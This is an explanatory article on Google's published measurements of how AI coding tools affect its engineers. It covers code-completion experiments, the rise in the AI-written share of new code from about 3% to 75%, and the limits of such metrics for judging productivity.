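# Google's measurements of how AI affects its own software engineering

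## How do Google's engineers work, and what can be measured?

Google has tens of thousands of software engineers, and since 2022 it has published measurements of how AI tools affect their work. These include a field experiment on a tool that suggests code as an engineer types, a randomized trial with 96 engineers, and figures, updated over time, for how much of the company's new code comes from AI. Google has also published accounts of large code migrations (systematic changes across a codebase, such as replacing an old library) and an October 2026 report on whether AI is speeding up AI development at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory.

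Some of these numbers measure how often engineers use a tool, some measure how long a task takes, and a few measure how fast a whole organisation works. They are easier to tell apart if you know what a Google engineer does between starting a change and getting it into the codebase.

### One change, from first edit to submission

Most of Google's code is stored in a monorepo, a single shared repository. Each engineer edits a private copy of it in a workspace, usually with Cider V, Google's variant of Microsoft's VS Code. By 2023, Cider V accounted for 80% of development in the main codebase, according to *How Google Built Cider* (2026).

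AI entered at the typing stage with code completion, which shows the next piece of code in grey ahead of the cursor. The engineer presses Tab to accept it. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reports on an early version. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes two more features that Cider V had by the summer of 2024. One adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and the other takes a request in plain English and proposes an edit. There is also a chat assistant, which more than 10,000 people used over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) analyses the logs of 372 of these users, drawn at random from those who had made more than ten requests.

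Next the engineer builds (compiles) the program and runs the tests closest to the edited files. *Large sequence models for software development activities* (Maniatis and Tarlow, 2023) describes an AI tool that proposes repairs when a build breaks. A coding agent, an AI system that plans, edits, runs and tests code over many steps, can now take over much of this loop.

Once the change seems to work, the engineer packages it as a changelist, Google's name for one proposed set of code changes (most other companies call it a pull request). A system called TAP then finds and runs every test in the monorepo that depends on the edited code. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) found that in September 2025 the median time between a test failure notice and the engineer's next edit was 27 minutes. The agent described in the paper uses that time to try to have a repair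 ready when the engineer returns.

Finally, a colleague reviews the changelist and leaves comments. The author answers them and edits the code until the reviewer writes "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the change goes into the monorepo. Google Research's *Resolving code review comments with ML* reports that the author actively works for about 60 minutes on average between sending a change for review and submitting it. The AI tool at this step reads a reviewer's comment and proposes an edit to resolve it.

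### What the logs contain

Google runs its own versions of nearly all these tools, and every tool writes a log. Maniatis and Tarlow say the company has stored every operation on its code for decades, so that in principle one could replay the history of the codebase edit by edit. (Google also trains its coding models on these records.)

*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes InSession, a system that turns clicks into hours of work. InSession groups an engineer's actions into one session if they fall on the same day, come within ten minutes of each other and share a task identifier, such as a changelist number. Adding up sessions gives coding time, reviewing time and "shepherding" time, which is the time the code's author spends on reviewers' feedback.

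To check the results, the team asked 25 engineers to keep a diary for a day. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect disagreement, logs and diaries agreed at 0.81 for reviewing and 0.69 for coding. For "development time", the total of all development activities, agreement was only 0.45. Changes in logging also affect the measurements. When the team began recording the moments at which people switch into and out of the review tool, measured reviewing activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week. The increase came entirely from better logging, but a comparison of the months before and after would have made it look as if engineers were reviewing more.

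The measurements also have gaps. *Measuring Developer Productivity* (Jaspan and Green, 2024) lists the known ones as production management, experimentation, and the modelling and training work of machine learning. These gaps may not matter much for an engineer who works on Gmail, but they matter more for anyone who wants to know how fast an AI laboratory is moving, since experiments and training runs are a large part of its work.

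### Usage, time, output and overall progress

Usage is the easiest thing to count. One common measure is the acceptance rate, the fraction of shown suggestions that engineers accept. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, count a suggestion as shown if it stays on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer isn't typing. Another measure is the AI-written share, the fraction of new code that Google attributes to AI. Chandra and Tabachnyk divide the characters engineers accept from suggestions by all the characters they accept or type, leaving pasted code out of the denominator. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the company's share at 75% in April 2026, a figure that EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) repeats. By October he considered the percentage less relevant and said Google now follows productivity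 and quality, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

Usage can rise without saving engineers any time. For example, an engineer might be able to type a 600-character function in three minutes (the numbers here are invented). Code completion suggests the whole function, and the engineer accepts it, spends a minute and a half reading it, finds a mistake, and spends another minute and a half retyping 60 characters. The AI-written share is 600 out of 660 characters, or 91%, but the engineer has saved no time. Chandra and Tabachnyk acknowledge this problem, writing that the author of code increasingly becomes a reviewer of it, and that the effort of reviewing has to be weighed against what the suggestion adds.

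A second kind of measurement is how long the work takes. This can be time on task, meaning the minutes an engineer spends on a set task, or the time for a single step, such as answering review comments. In a study outside Google, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers used early-2025 tools, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of current agents, but it shows that skilled people can choose to use a tool and lose time by it.

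The third kind of measure is output, such as changelists per week or lines of code. Engineers can produce more units without doing more work, by writing wordier code or splitting one changelist into three. Jaspan and colleagues mention a case unrelated to AI, in which engineers on a new version control system got their changes reviewed more quickly because the system made it easier to create many small ones. Raising output can also create more work for someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer wanted twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. Throughput went up, but the load on each reviewer doubled.

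Google's measurements are weakest on what executives would most like to know, whether the whole organisation gets products to users sooner. Verdecchia and Bogner (2026), in *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice*, interviewed Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green, who study engineering productivity at Google, in August 2026. Jaspan said there is still no way to measure velocity across the whole life of a piece of software, from the first idea to the release to all users. Google can time certain stretches, such as code review or the wait between submission and launch. It also has no good log-based measure of code quality, though the team has tried to build one. The lack of a quality measure seems to me the bigger problem for assessing AI tools, because a team that claims to have gained speed can't easily show that its code didn't get worse as a result.

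### Compared with what?

If Google gives everyone a new tool in June and they submit fewer changelists in July, the cause could be the tool or something else, such as the World Cup. Green told Verdecchia and Bogner that the tournament had a measurable effect on engineering productivity in some places at some moments, and that presidential elections do too. A comparison group of engineers who work through the same weeks without the tool deals with this problem. The tournament affects both groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes its effect.

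How people end up in each group matters a great deal. A randomized controlled trial assigns them by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and by the tool. Paradis and colleagues ran such a trial with 96 engineers. Google's tool builders also run quick randomized tests of single features, but Green said experiments on how engineers work are rare, because Google can't simply order a tenth of them to work differently for a study. The team more often compares the same people before and after a change, or matches users of a tool with similar engineers who don't use it.

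A before-and-after comparison is easier to run because it needs no control group, but it mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including novelty. Green gave the example of a change that looks good for four weeks and terrible four weeks later. The remedy is to withhold the new feature from a small group, perhaps 1% of users, even after everyone else has it.

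Matching has a different weakness, because engineers who use AI heavily may differ from the rest in other ways, or may just be having a busy week. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) addresses both problems with 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers at Microsoft. It compares each engineer with themselves, at equal amounts of coding time, and estimates 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest AI use than in weeks without any. The design is careful, but the estimate still depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured affects both AI use and pull requests. Assigning AI use at random would have made that assumption unnecessary.

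The weakest evidence is an engineer's own estimate of the time saved, because it requires imagining how long the same job would have taken without the tool. Developers in the trial by Becker and colleagues thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. People who know about this gap seem to answer more cautiously. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work, and METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

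Randomized trials are getting harder to run, however. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) tried to repeat its earlier experiment, but 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data) from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates because of which people and tasks were missing.

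### Converting time saved into speed

Paradis and colleagues summarise their trial by saying that engineers with AI were about 21% faster, but their formula gives the reduction in time, not the increase in speed. If a task used to take 100 minutes and now takes 79, an eight-hour day fits 6.1 such tasks instead of 4.8. Cutting the time per task by a fraction *s* multiplies the number of tasks per hour by 1/(1 − *s*). Here that is 1/0.79, or about 1.27, so 21% less time means about 27% more tasks per hour.

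The percentage of time saved and the percentage gain in tasks per hour diverge as the effect grows. Taking 10% less time per task means completing 11% more tasks per hour, while taking 50% less time means completing 100% more. If tasks take 19% longer, engineers complete 16% fewer per hour. Confusing the two measures can distort comparisons between studies. Paradis and colleagues compared their 21% reduction in time with a 26% rise in pull requests from earlier field experiments with GitHub Copilot. A 21% reduction in time is equivalent to 27% more tasks per hour, so the two results are closer than they look.

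None of this applies directly to a whole working day. If an engineer spends two of eight hours on the kind of task that AI shortens by 21%, AI saves about 25 minutes. Even if the engineer spends all of that time on the usual mix of work, the day's output rises by between 5% and 6%.

### The main publications

The table gives the main publications and statements in order of date.

| Date | Source | What it measured | Design |
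|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | Use of code completion; time between one build or test run and the next | Field experiment with a comparison group |
| 2023 | Google Research | Review comments that authors resolve with AI edits | Usage logs |
| May 2023 | Maniatis and Tarlow | Engineers' feedback on three AI tools | Description of tools in use |
| June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk | Acceptance rate; AI-written share | Usage logs |
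| October 2024 | Paradis and colleagues | Time on task | Randomized controlled trial |
| From 2024 | Google's accounts of code migrations | AI's share of the edits; time saved | Experience reports, no control group |
| April 2026 | Pichai's statement, in EconoTimes | AI-written share | Company figure |
| October 2026 | Ziftci and colleagues | Correctness of AI repairs; how many repairs engineers preview and apply | Expert ratings, then usage logs |
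| October 2026 | Google DeepMind's report | Pace of AI development in the laboratory | Internal data over time |

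## Did the first machine-learned code completion save time?

For the earliest result in the table, from July 2022, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 engineers who had a new kind of code completion with a control group over three months. Coding iteration time, the time between one build or test run and the next, was 6% shorter for engineers who saw its single-line suggestions. The tool probably saved some time, but the gaps between builds can shrink without anyone finishing their work earlier, and Google published too little about the experiment to settle how much of the 6% was a real time saving.

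### How the system worked

Code completion is older than language models. Traditionally, the suggestions come from a semantic engine, a rule-based program that parses code much as a compiler does and tracks which classes, functions and variables exist. When an engineer types an object's name and then a dot, the engine can list the methods that the object has. Google's engines have access to the full repository, so the list is reliable. However, they usually suggest only one token (roughly, one word of code) at a time, and a long list of valid methods doesn't help the engineer much in choosing the right one.

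Google trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on its monorepo by hiding the rest of a line, and some of the lines after it, and having the model fill in the missing code. The model had about 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but a bigger one would have been slower and more expensive to run. It covered eight languages: C++, Java, Python, Go, TypeScript, Kotlin, Dart and Proto (Google's language for describing data formats). Its input was the 1,000 to 2,000 tokens around the cursor. It had no access to code outside that window, or to functions added since its training, so it sometimes produced a plausible call to a function that didn't exist.

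Google's "hybrid" system combined the two programs so that each made up for the other's weakness. In the menu of single-token suggestions, the transformer only changed the order. As the engineer typed, the editor queried both programs at once. The engine returned valid tokens, and the transformer returned several predictions for the rest of the line. The system compared the first token of each prediction with the engine's list and moved the top three matches to the top of the menu. Every item came from the engine, so re-ranking couldn't introduce an invented name. It also added no delay, because the transformer typically took about 40 milliseconds, less than the engine. Of the completions that engineers accepted, re-ranking had moved 28% up the menu and 0.4% down. Engineers also typed over 10% fewer characters before accepting a suggestion.

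The longer suggestions, in grey text, came from the transformer itself. For a multi-line completion, the system ran the single-line model repeatedly, using a learned threshold to decide whether to continue to another line. While an engineer browsed a menu of methods, the editor also showed the transformer's continuation of the highlighted item, so someone new to a library could see a whole call with its parameters filled in.

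Before showing a longer suggestion, the engine checked whether the object existed, whether the call had the right number of parameters, and whether the value had the right type. The checks had to finish within 100 milliseconds, so the engine used stored syntax trees (structured representations of the code) instead of compiling anything. In Go, about 8% of suggestions contained compilation errors, and the engine caught and removed 80% of those.

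In the first six weeks of these checks, the acceptance rate for single-line completions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without checks. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that engineers had come to trust the suggestions more. Even if engineers had never accepted broken code, removing six suggestions in 100 would raise the acceptance rate by only about 7%, so most of the increase must have another cause. Greater trust is a plausible cause, but the languages with and without checks may also differ in other ways, including in who writes them.

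### What engineers accepted

Tabachnyk and Nikolov report single-line and multi-line completions separately.

| | Single-line | Multi-line |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers using it | More than 10,000 | More than 5,000 |
| Share of all code added by the model | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | 34% |
| Average characters per acceptance | 21 | 73 |
| Reduction in coding iteration time | 6% | Not reported |

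The 3% AI-written share that other papers quote from this work appears to be the sum of 2.6% and 0.6%, although those two figures come from groups of different sizes. Meta's first paper on its own completion tool, *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), compares Google's 3% with 8% at Meta. A follow-up, *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024), suggests that Google's tool showed fewer or shorter suggestions, and that the semantic checks may explain why fewer appeared. But if the checks removed as few suggestions in other languages as they did in Go, they can't explain much of the gap between 3% and 8%.

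These percentages correspond to very little typing. For every 10,000 characters of new code, single-line completion supplied about 260. At 21 characters each, that is about 12 accepted suggestions out of roughly 50 shown, given the 25% acceptance rate. Someone who types 200 characters a minute would save about 80 seconds of typing, minus the time spent reading the suggestions.

The 6% is a little surprising, because typing is only part of what happens between two builds, so typing 2.6% fewer characters should shorten the gap by less than 2.6%. Completion would have to save time in some other way, which is quite possible. For example, it could spare the engineer a search for the order of a function's parameters. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage data from GitHub Copilot with users' ratings of their own productivity. It concludes that "coding is not typing"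 and that a rough suggestion can be more useful than a perfect but obvious one if it gives the engineer something to work from. But the gap could also have shortened for reasons that reflect less well on completion.

### Faster work or smaller steps?

The time a change takes is the number of iterations multiplied by their average length. Google reported the effect on iteration length but gave no figure for the number of iterations.

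A change might take five hours, split into ten 30-minute stretches of coding that each end in a build or test run. If completion cuts each stretch by 6%, to 28.2 minutes, and the engineer still needs ten, the change takes 18 minutes less. If the engineer now needs eleven, the change takes about ten minutes longer than before, even though coding iteration time is still down by 6%. Completion stops saving time once the engineer needs about 6.4% more iterations (1/0.94 ≈ 1.064).

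An engineer might well build more often with AI, because running the code is a quick way to check whether a suggestion works. Some evidence for this comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed randomized experiments with GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool, at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Copilot raised weekly builds by 38% (standard error about 13 percentage points) across the companies with build data. Pull requests rose by 26% (standard error 10 points). Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the extra builds could reflect trial and error, with developers accepting a suggestion and compiling to see if it works.

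The two companies with build data had very different results. At Accenture, builds rose by 92% and pull requests by an uncertain 18%, while the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, which looks like trial and error. At Microsoft, builds rose by 23% and pull requests by 27%, and the success rate hardly moved, as you'd expect if people were simply getting more done. The Microsoft pattern seems the better guess for Google, because its semantic engine had already removed many bad suggestions and engineers had less need to compile just to catch them. Engineers still have to run tests to find code that compiles but does the wrong thing.

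More frequent builds can accompany faster work. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (Jaspan and Green, 2023) describes an experiment in which Google gave 15% of its developers faster build machines without telling them. According to DX's *Build times and developer productivity*, a summary of the article, the median developer's builds became just a few seconds faster, and nobody's behaviour changed for two months. In the third month, the developers with faster machines began to run one more build a week on average, and their active time on small and medium changes was 11% lower. The change persisted when the researchers extended the experiment by two months. The completion experiment lasted only three months. If habits took as long to change there, the 6% could be an average over a period when engineers were still getting used to the tool.

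Breaks are another complication. DX reports that developers at Google check email, get coffee or go to lunch while a build runs, depending on how long they expect it to take. Tabachnyk and Nikolov don't explain whether they stop timing when an engineer walks away. If they don't stop, their measurements include breaks, which should affect both groups about equally but add noise and make the 6% harder to convert into minutes of work.

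Active time per changelist avoids most of these problems because it covers all the iterations a change needs and excludes breaks. Google used this measure in a later experiment on AI repairs for broken builds. Google Research's *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* also states that Google randomly assigned half of all its developers to the tool and compared the two halves after 11 weeks.

### How certain is the 6%?

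For the 2022 experiment, Tabachnyk and Nikolov mention a control group but don't give its size or say how Google chose its members. The first users may have been volunteers, or teams whose languages the model handled best. Google's tool builders often run randomized tests, so random assignment is a fair guess, but readers in 2022 could not check it.

Google described the uncertainty only with the phrase "at a 90% confidence level", which presumably means that a 90% confidence interval around the 6% reduction excludes zero. At worst, the interval only just excludes zero and runs from almost 0% to 12%. The more usual 95% interval would then run from about 1% longer to 13% shorter. With more than 10,000 users, the actual interval could easily be much narrower, but Google didn't publish it.

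The experiment tested at least two outcomes. The original post also claimed that engineers with completion made fewer context switches. On 6 September 2022, six weeks after publication, Google added a note at the top saying that it had removed this claim because it "could not be confirmed with statistical significance". Google kept the 6% figure. Each test at the 90% level has a 10% chance of finding a difference where none exists. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%, and it rises with each further outcome tested.

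Google didn't confirm a drop in context switches, but there may have been one. Leaving the editor less often is one of the main benefits people hope to get from AI assistants, according to *Evolving with AI* (2026), and a tool that fills in parameters might well save an engineer a look at the documentation. But JetBrains' *AI tool switching is stealth friction* (2026) describes a study of 800 developers between October 2022 and October 2024 in which window switching rose among AI users and not among the others. In an accompanying survey, 74% of the AI users hadn't noticed any increase. The developers chose whether to use AI, and ChatGPT came out during the study, so some of the extra switching may have been trips to a chatbot in another window, which would tell us little about completion inside the editor.

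A later Google paper, *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026), instead measured how long engineers spent on each search outside the editor. Searches became 3.6% shorter on average (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 3.9%) after engineers began using Transform Code, which edits code in response to a plain-English request. The estimate is precise, but it doesn't cover the number of searches, and it compares engineers who adopted the tool with others who didn't.

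### What replaced the 2022 figures

The 2022 usage figures are long out of date as a description of Google's tools. Chandra and Tabachnyk report that by June 2024 engineers accepted 37% of suggestions. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that in March 2025 they accepted 45%, and that the average accepted suggestion added 62 characters. By then the AI-written share of code had grown about ninefold, even on a count that includes most pasted code.

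Google also replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter model with larger ones that take in up to 8,000 tokens, including recent edits from other open files. In a two-week randomized test with more than 2,500 engineers per group, better selection of this context raised the acceptance rate by 5% and the share of code written by AI by 11%, even though the median suggestion took 46% longer to arrive. A cache that reuses earlier predictions as the engineer keeps typing raised the acceptance rate by 17% and the AI-written share by 41%. Tabachnyk and colleagues describe both measures as "proxy" metrics for productivity.

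They don't give a new estimate of how much time completion saves. Their main productivity analysis covers Transform Code, which engineers adopted gradually over 2024, so adopters could be compared with engineers who hadn't yet adopted it. They say this method wouldn't work for completion, which appears automatically. A long randomized test would work, but Google would have to withhold completion from a group of engineers for months, which they consider costly. The randomized trial by Paradis and colleagues tested a hybrid completion tool much like the 2022 one, but only together with other AI features. The 6% figure still seems to be Google's latest published time estimate for completion alone, although the model behind it has since been replaced.

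Completion has also become a smaller part of how AI helps Google's engineers. In April 2026, Addy Osmani of Google wrote that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week (quoted in Willison, 2026). When an engineer uses an agent, the time between two builds may no longer include any of the engineer's own work.

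## What does it mean that AI writes most of Google's code?

On 22 April 2026, Pichai announced that AI generated 75% of new code at Google; in 2022 the share was about 3%. Agents are probably a large part of why it grew so quickly. Google has published an exact formula only for the June 2024 figure of 50%, but AI clearly writes far more of the code than it used to. Even a precisely defined share is a poor measure of speed, because engineers could be working much faster, a little faster or more slowly than before while AI generates 75% of new code.

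### From 3% to 75%

The early figures came from the people who build Google's coding tools. Tabachnyk and Nikolov's two results for 2022 add up to about 3% of code characters, and in June 2024 Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that code completion supplied 50%.

Since then, executives have announced the figures, often to investors. On an earnings call in late October 2024, Pichai (2024) said that AI generated "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. McKenna (2024) left out the word "new" in the headline *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*. That changes the meaning a great deal, because Pichai was describing the code Google now adds to its monorepo, which already holds decades of code that people wrote by hand.

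By April 2025 Pichai put the share at "well over 30 percent", according to Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. That October, in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), an analyst asked Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company Alphabet, where she saw room to save money. She said, in part, that AI was generating nearly half of all code. In early 2026 she gave a similar answer to a question about efficiency in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, but attributed the code to agents. The 75% figure comes from a blog post by Pichai, which The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* summarises.

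| Date | Who | Figure or wording | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Tabachnyk and Nikolov | About 3% | Characters of code |
| June 2024 | Chandra and Tabachnyk | "50% of code characters" | Accepted characters, divided by accepted plus typed |
| October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code" | Not given |
| April 2025 | Pichai, in Free Press Journal | "well over 30 percent" | Not given |
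| October 2025 | Ashkenazi, in Alphabet's transcript | "nearly half of all code generated by AI" | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Ashkenazi, in Alphabet's transcript | "About 50% of our codes are written by agents" | Not given |
| April 2026 | Pichai, in The Decoder | 75% of new code, up from 50% in autumn 2025 | Not given |

Ashkenazi's two statements make different claims, because AI-generated code includes code completion as well as code written by agents. She may have been loosely restating the autumn figure, or agents may have written half of Google's new code by early 2026, with completion adding more. Google hasn't published a breakdown. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Pichai called the company's way of working "truly agentic" in April, which suggests that agents account for much of the rise from 50% to 75%.

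### What the June 2024 figure counts

Chandra and Tabachnyk give their definition in a footnote. As a formula, it is:

AI-written share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The formula excludes pasted text. Suppose an engineer types 500 characters, accepts 500 from AI suggestions and pastes 1,000 from another file. The formula gives 500 ÷ (500 + 500), or 50%, but AI suggestions supplied 500 of the 2,000 characters the engineer put into the file, or 25%.

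Leaving out pasted text makes sense for a team that wants to know how much typing its tool replaces, because an engineer who copies a block from another file wasn't going to type it anyway. But the formula also leaves out AI-written code that an engineer copies from a chatbot.

The formula counts characters when the engineer accepts them and, as the footnote states it, doesn't subtract any that the engineer later deletes. For example, an engineer might accept a 400-character suggestion, then delete 300 of those characters and type 300 new ones. The AI-written share is then 400 out of 700, or 57%, although only 100 of the 400 characters left in the file (25%) came from AI. The more an engineer rewrites suggestions, the more the formula overstates what AI contributed to the finished code.

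### Why a half in June could be a quarter in October

Four months after Google's tool builders reported 50%, its chief executive reported "more than a quarter". The two figures probably have different denominators, since engineers are unlikely to have cut back on AI in between.

If pasted text makes up a fraction *p* of all the characters engineers enter, a 50% share under the June formula is 50% × (1 − *p*) of all characters entered. If *p* is 30%, that share is 35%. It would fall to 25% only if engineers pasted as many characters as they typed and accepted combined.

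There is some evidence for this much pasting. Tabachnyk and colleagues' count for March 2025, which includes most pasted code, was about nine times the 2022 share of 3%. That is about 27%, in the same range as Pichai's figures for October 2024 and April 2025. By the June formula, the share in March 2025 would presumably have been at least 50%. So pasted text could well explain most of the gap.

Other differences may have contributed. Chandra and Tabachnyk measured completion inside Google's own editor, but "all new code at Google" could include code from other editors, or code that ordinary scripts generate. Pichai's figure might also cover only code that engineers submit, by which time they have deleted the suggestions that didn't work. (Strictly speaking, "more than a quarter" is also true of a half, but an executive who could have announced 50% to investors would surely have done so.)

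For its figures since June 2024, Google hasn't disclosed whether it counts characters, lines or changelists, how it classifies a suggestion that an engineer has partly rewritten, or whether it counts large automated migrations as new code. A few migrations that each touch many files could raise the share of code attributed to AI without changing how most engineers work.

Agents create a further problem because they edit files directly, so the engineer neither types the characters nor accepts them one suggestion at a time. The June formula has no obvious place for these characters, unless approving a whole changelist counts as accepting every character in it. Google has presumably extended or replaced the formula, but hasn't explained how. Pichai gave the 50% for autumn 2025 and the 75% for April 2026 together, so these two figures probably share a definition, but earlier figures may not be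 comparable with them.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. EconoTimes compares Google's 75% with a survey by the code-quality company Sonar, in which 979 people estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In another survey, for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 technology managers put their organisation's weekly share between 51% and 75%, counting code that AI had "significantly refactored". Google's share rose from above 30% to about 50% during 2025, which is close to Sonar's average, so Google may be less unusual than the 75% makes it look. However, survey answers are guesses, and "significantly assisted" is a looser standard than "generated".

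### How Google raised the share

Chandra and Tabachnyk credit improvements to both the models and the interface. Google moved to larger models, chose their context better, and tuned them on logs of suggestions that engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected. Corrections are particularly useful for training because they contain the code the engineer wanted.

They describe the process as a funnel. The top is every moment at which AI could help, and the bottom is the code that engineers accept. Opportunities drop out because the model isn't confident enough to make a suggestion, responds too late, or predicts the wrong thing, or because the engineer doesn't notice the suggestion. These losses compound, so modest improvements at every stage can raise the total by more than half. In an invented example, if 80% of opportunities survive each of four stages, 41% reach the end, and if 90% survive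 each stage, 66% do.

A faster response helps because a suggestion for the rest of a line is useless once the engineer has typed the line. The interface also matters. The features that did best appeared automatically and took one keypress or click to accept, while experiments in which engineers had to remember to call up a feature "failed to scale". That was before agents were common. Engineers have to start agents themselves, yet more than 40,000 engineers were using them every week by April 2026, so people evidently will remember to use a tool if it does enough for them.

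The acceptance rate explains only a small part of the growth. A share of 3% means about 0.03 AI characters for every typed one, and a share of 50% means one for one, which is roughly a 30-fold increase. Over the same two years, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions went from 25% to an overall rate of 37%, or about 1.5 times as high. Most of the growth must therefore have come from showing more suggestions and longer ones. (If the 2022 figure included pasted text in its denominator, the true increase was smaller. With pasted text at half of all characters, it would have been about 16-fold, still far more than the acceptance rate can explain.)

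A model trained on engineers' reactions gets better at producing code that they accept, but this may not save them much time, because the easiest code to get right is often code they could have typed without thinking. Chandra and Tabachnyk themselves call the percentage of new characters from AI a "rough measure of impact".

### How much time does a 75% share save?

AI writing three-quarters of the code would make engineers four times as fast only if they spent all their time writing code, every character took equally long to write by hand, and the AI's characters took none of their time.

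A slightly more realistic estimate uses three numbers. Let *w* be the fraction of working time that engineers spent writing code before they had AI, and *s* the share of code that AI writes. Let *r* be the time it takes to prompt for, read and fix AI code, as a fraction of the time it takes to write the same code by hand. Then the fraction of working time saved is *w* × *s* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose engineers spend 30% of their time writing code (*w*) and AI writes 75% of the code (*s*). If checking AI code takes half as long as writing it would have, engineers save about 11% of their time. If it takes 90% as long, they save about 2%, and if it takes 20% longer, they lose 4.5%. Even if checking took no time, they would save only 22.5%. Agents can save more because they also run tests and look for bugs, which in effect raises *w*. But the time saved depends on both *w* and the ratio of checking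 time to writing time (*r*), and we can't work out either from the share of code AI writes.

The calculation still treats every character as equally hard to write, and AI tends to write the easy ones first. For example, a change might have 1,500 characters of boilerplate (routine code such as imports and test set-up) and 500 characters of difficult logic. At 200 characters a minute, an engineer would type the boilerplate in seven and a half minutes. The logic might take four hours, nearly all of it spent thinking. If AI writes all the boilerplate and none of the logic, its share is 75%, but the engineer saves only about 3% of the time, minus the time spent reading the suggestions.

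The AI-written share of code can also greatly understate how much AI helps. An agent might save an engineer a day of work by finding a bug and fixing it with a one-character change, which would barely affect the share. This undercounting is probably a bigger problem for agents than for code completion, because an agent can do a lot of work that never ends up as new code.

#### The cost of reading

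Published figures allow a rough estimate of how long an engineer can spend reading a code completion suggestion before it takes more time than it saves. The average typing time saved per suggestion shown is the acceptance rate times the length of an accepted suggestion, divided by typing speed. At 200 characters a minute, the single-line suggestions of 2022, with 25% accepted at 21 characters each, saved about 1.6 seconds per suggestion shown. By March 2025, with 45% accepted at 62 characters each, the saving was 8.4 seconds. An engineer who spent two seconds looking at each suggestion would have lost a little time in 2022 and gained more than six seconds per suggestion in 2025.

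Longer suggestions take longer to read, so the real improvement was smaller than that. The estimate also leaves out any thinking that a suggestion saves or interrupts. It still suggests that time savings grew as the share rose up to 2025, at least for completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk say they manage the time spent reviewing mainly by setting targets for the acceptance rate. This makes sense, because at a higher acceptance rate developers read fewer rejected suggestions for each one they accept.

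An agent may produce a whole changelist at once, so the engineer has to understand code they didn't write, and then a colleague has to review it as well. In June 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Google employees were mocking the company's AI coding tools on Memegen, an internal meme site. According to DoNews' *谷歌员工内部嘲讽AI工具*, a short Chinese summary of that report, engineers complained that AI code needed a lot of checking and correcting despite the 75% figure. They also said that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to tests, builds and human review. 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026), another Chinese account, describes a split between managers who promote the tools and engineers who dispute how useful they are.

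Anonymous complaints and memes are weak evidence about the average engineer, since engineers who are content with their tools have less reason to post. But the claim about bottlenecks is plausible, because *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* describes much the same thing at a software company, where the load on each reviewer doubled.

#### Code that nobody would have written

The share also doesn't show whether AI is replacing engineers' work or adding to it. Suppose that in autumn 2025, when the share was 50%, engineers wrote 100 lines by hand for every 100 lines from AI. The share would reach 75% if engineers kept writing 100 lines while AI wrote 300, which would double the total amount of code. It would also reach 75% if the total stayed at 200 lines and engineers wrote only 50 of them, half as many as before. Google announced only the percentage, which fits both cases and everything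 in between.

Additional code can be valuable even though it doesn't show up as time saved on existing work. Engineers may now write tests that they used to skip, or build a small tool that would never have justified a week of someone's time. But some of the extra code will be wordier versions of what people would have written anyway, or scripts run once and forgotten. People or agents also have to maintain whatever stays in the codebase.

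According to Glasp's summary of a June 2025 interview, Pichai said that AI suggestions contributed to 30% of Google's code and that engineering velocity, Google's term for the rate at which its engineers get work done, was up 10%. A speed gain of about a third of the AI share is believable given the arithmetic above, but there's no reason to expect the same ratio at a share of 75% or 90%, because agents have changed both what AI writes and how much checking it needs.

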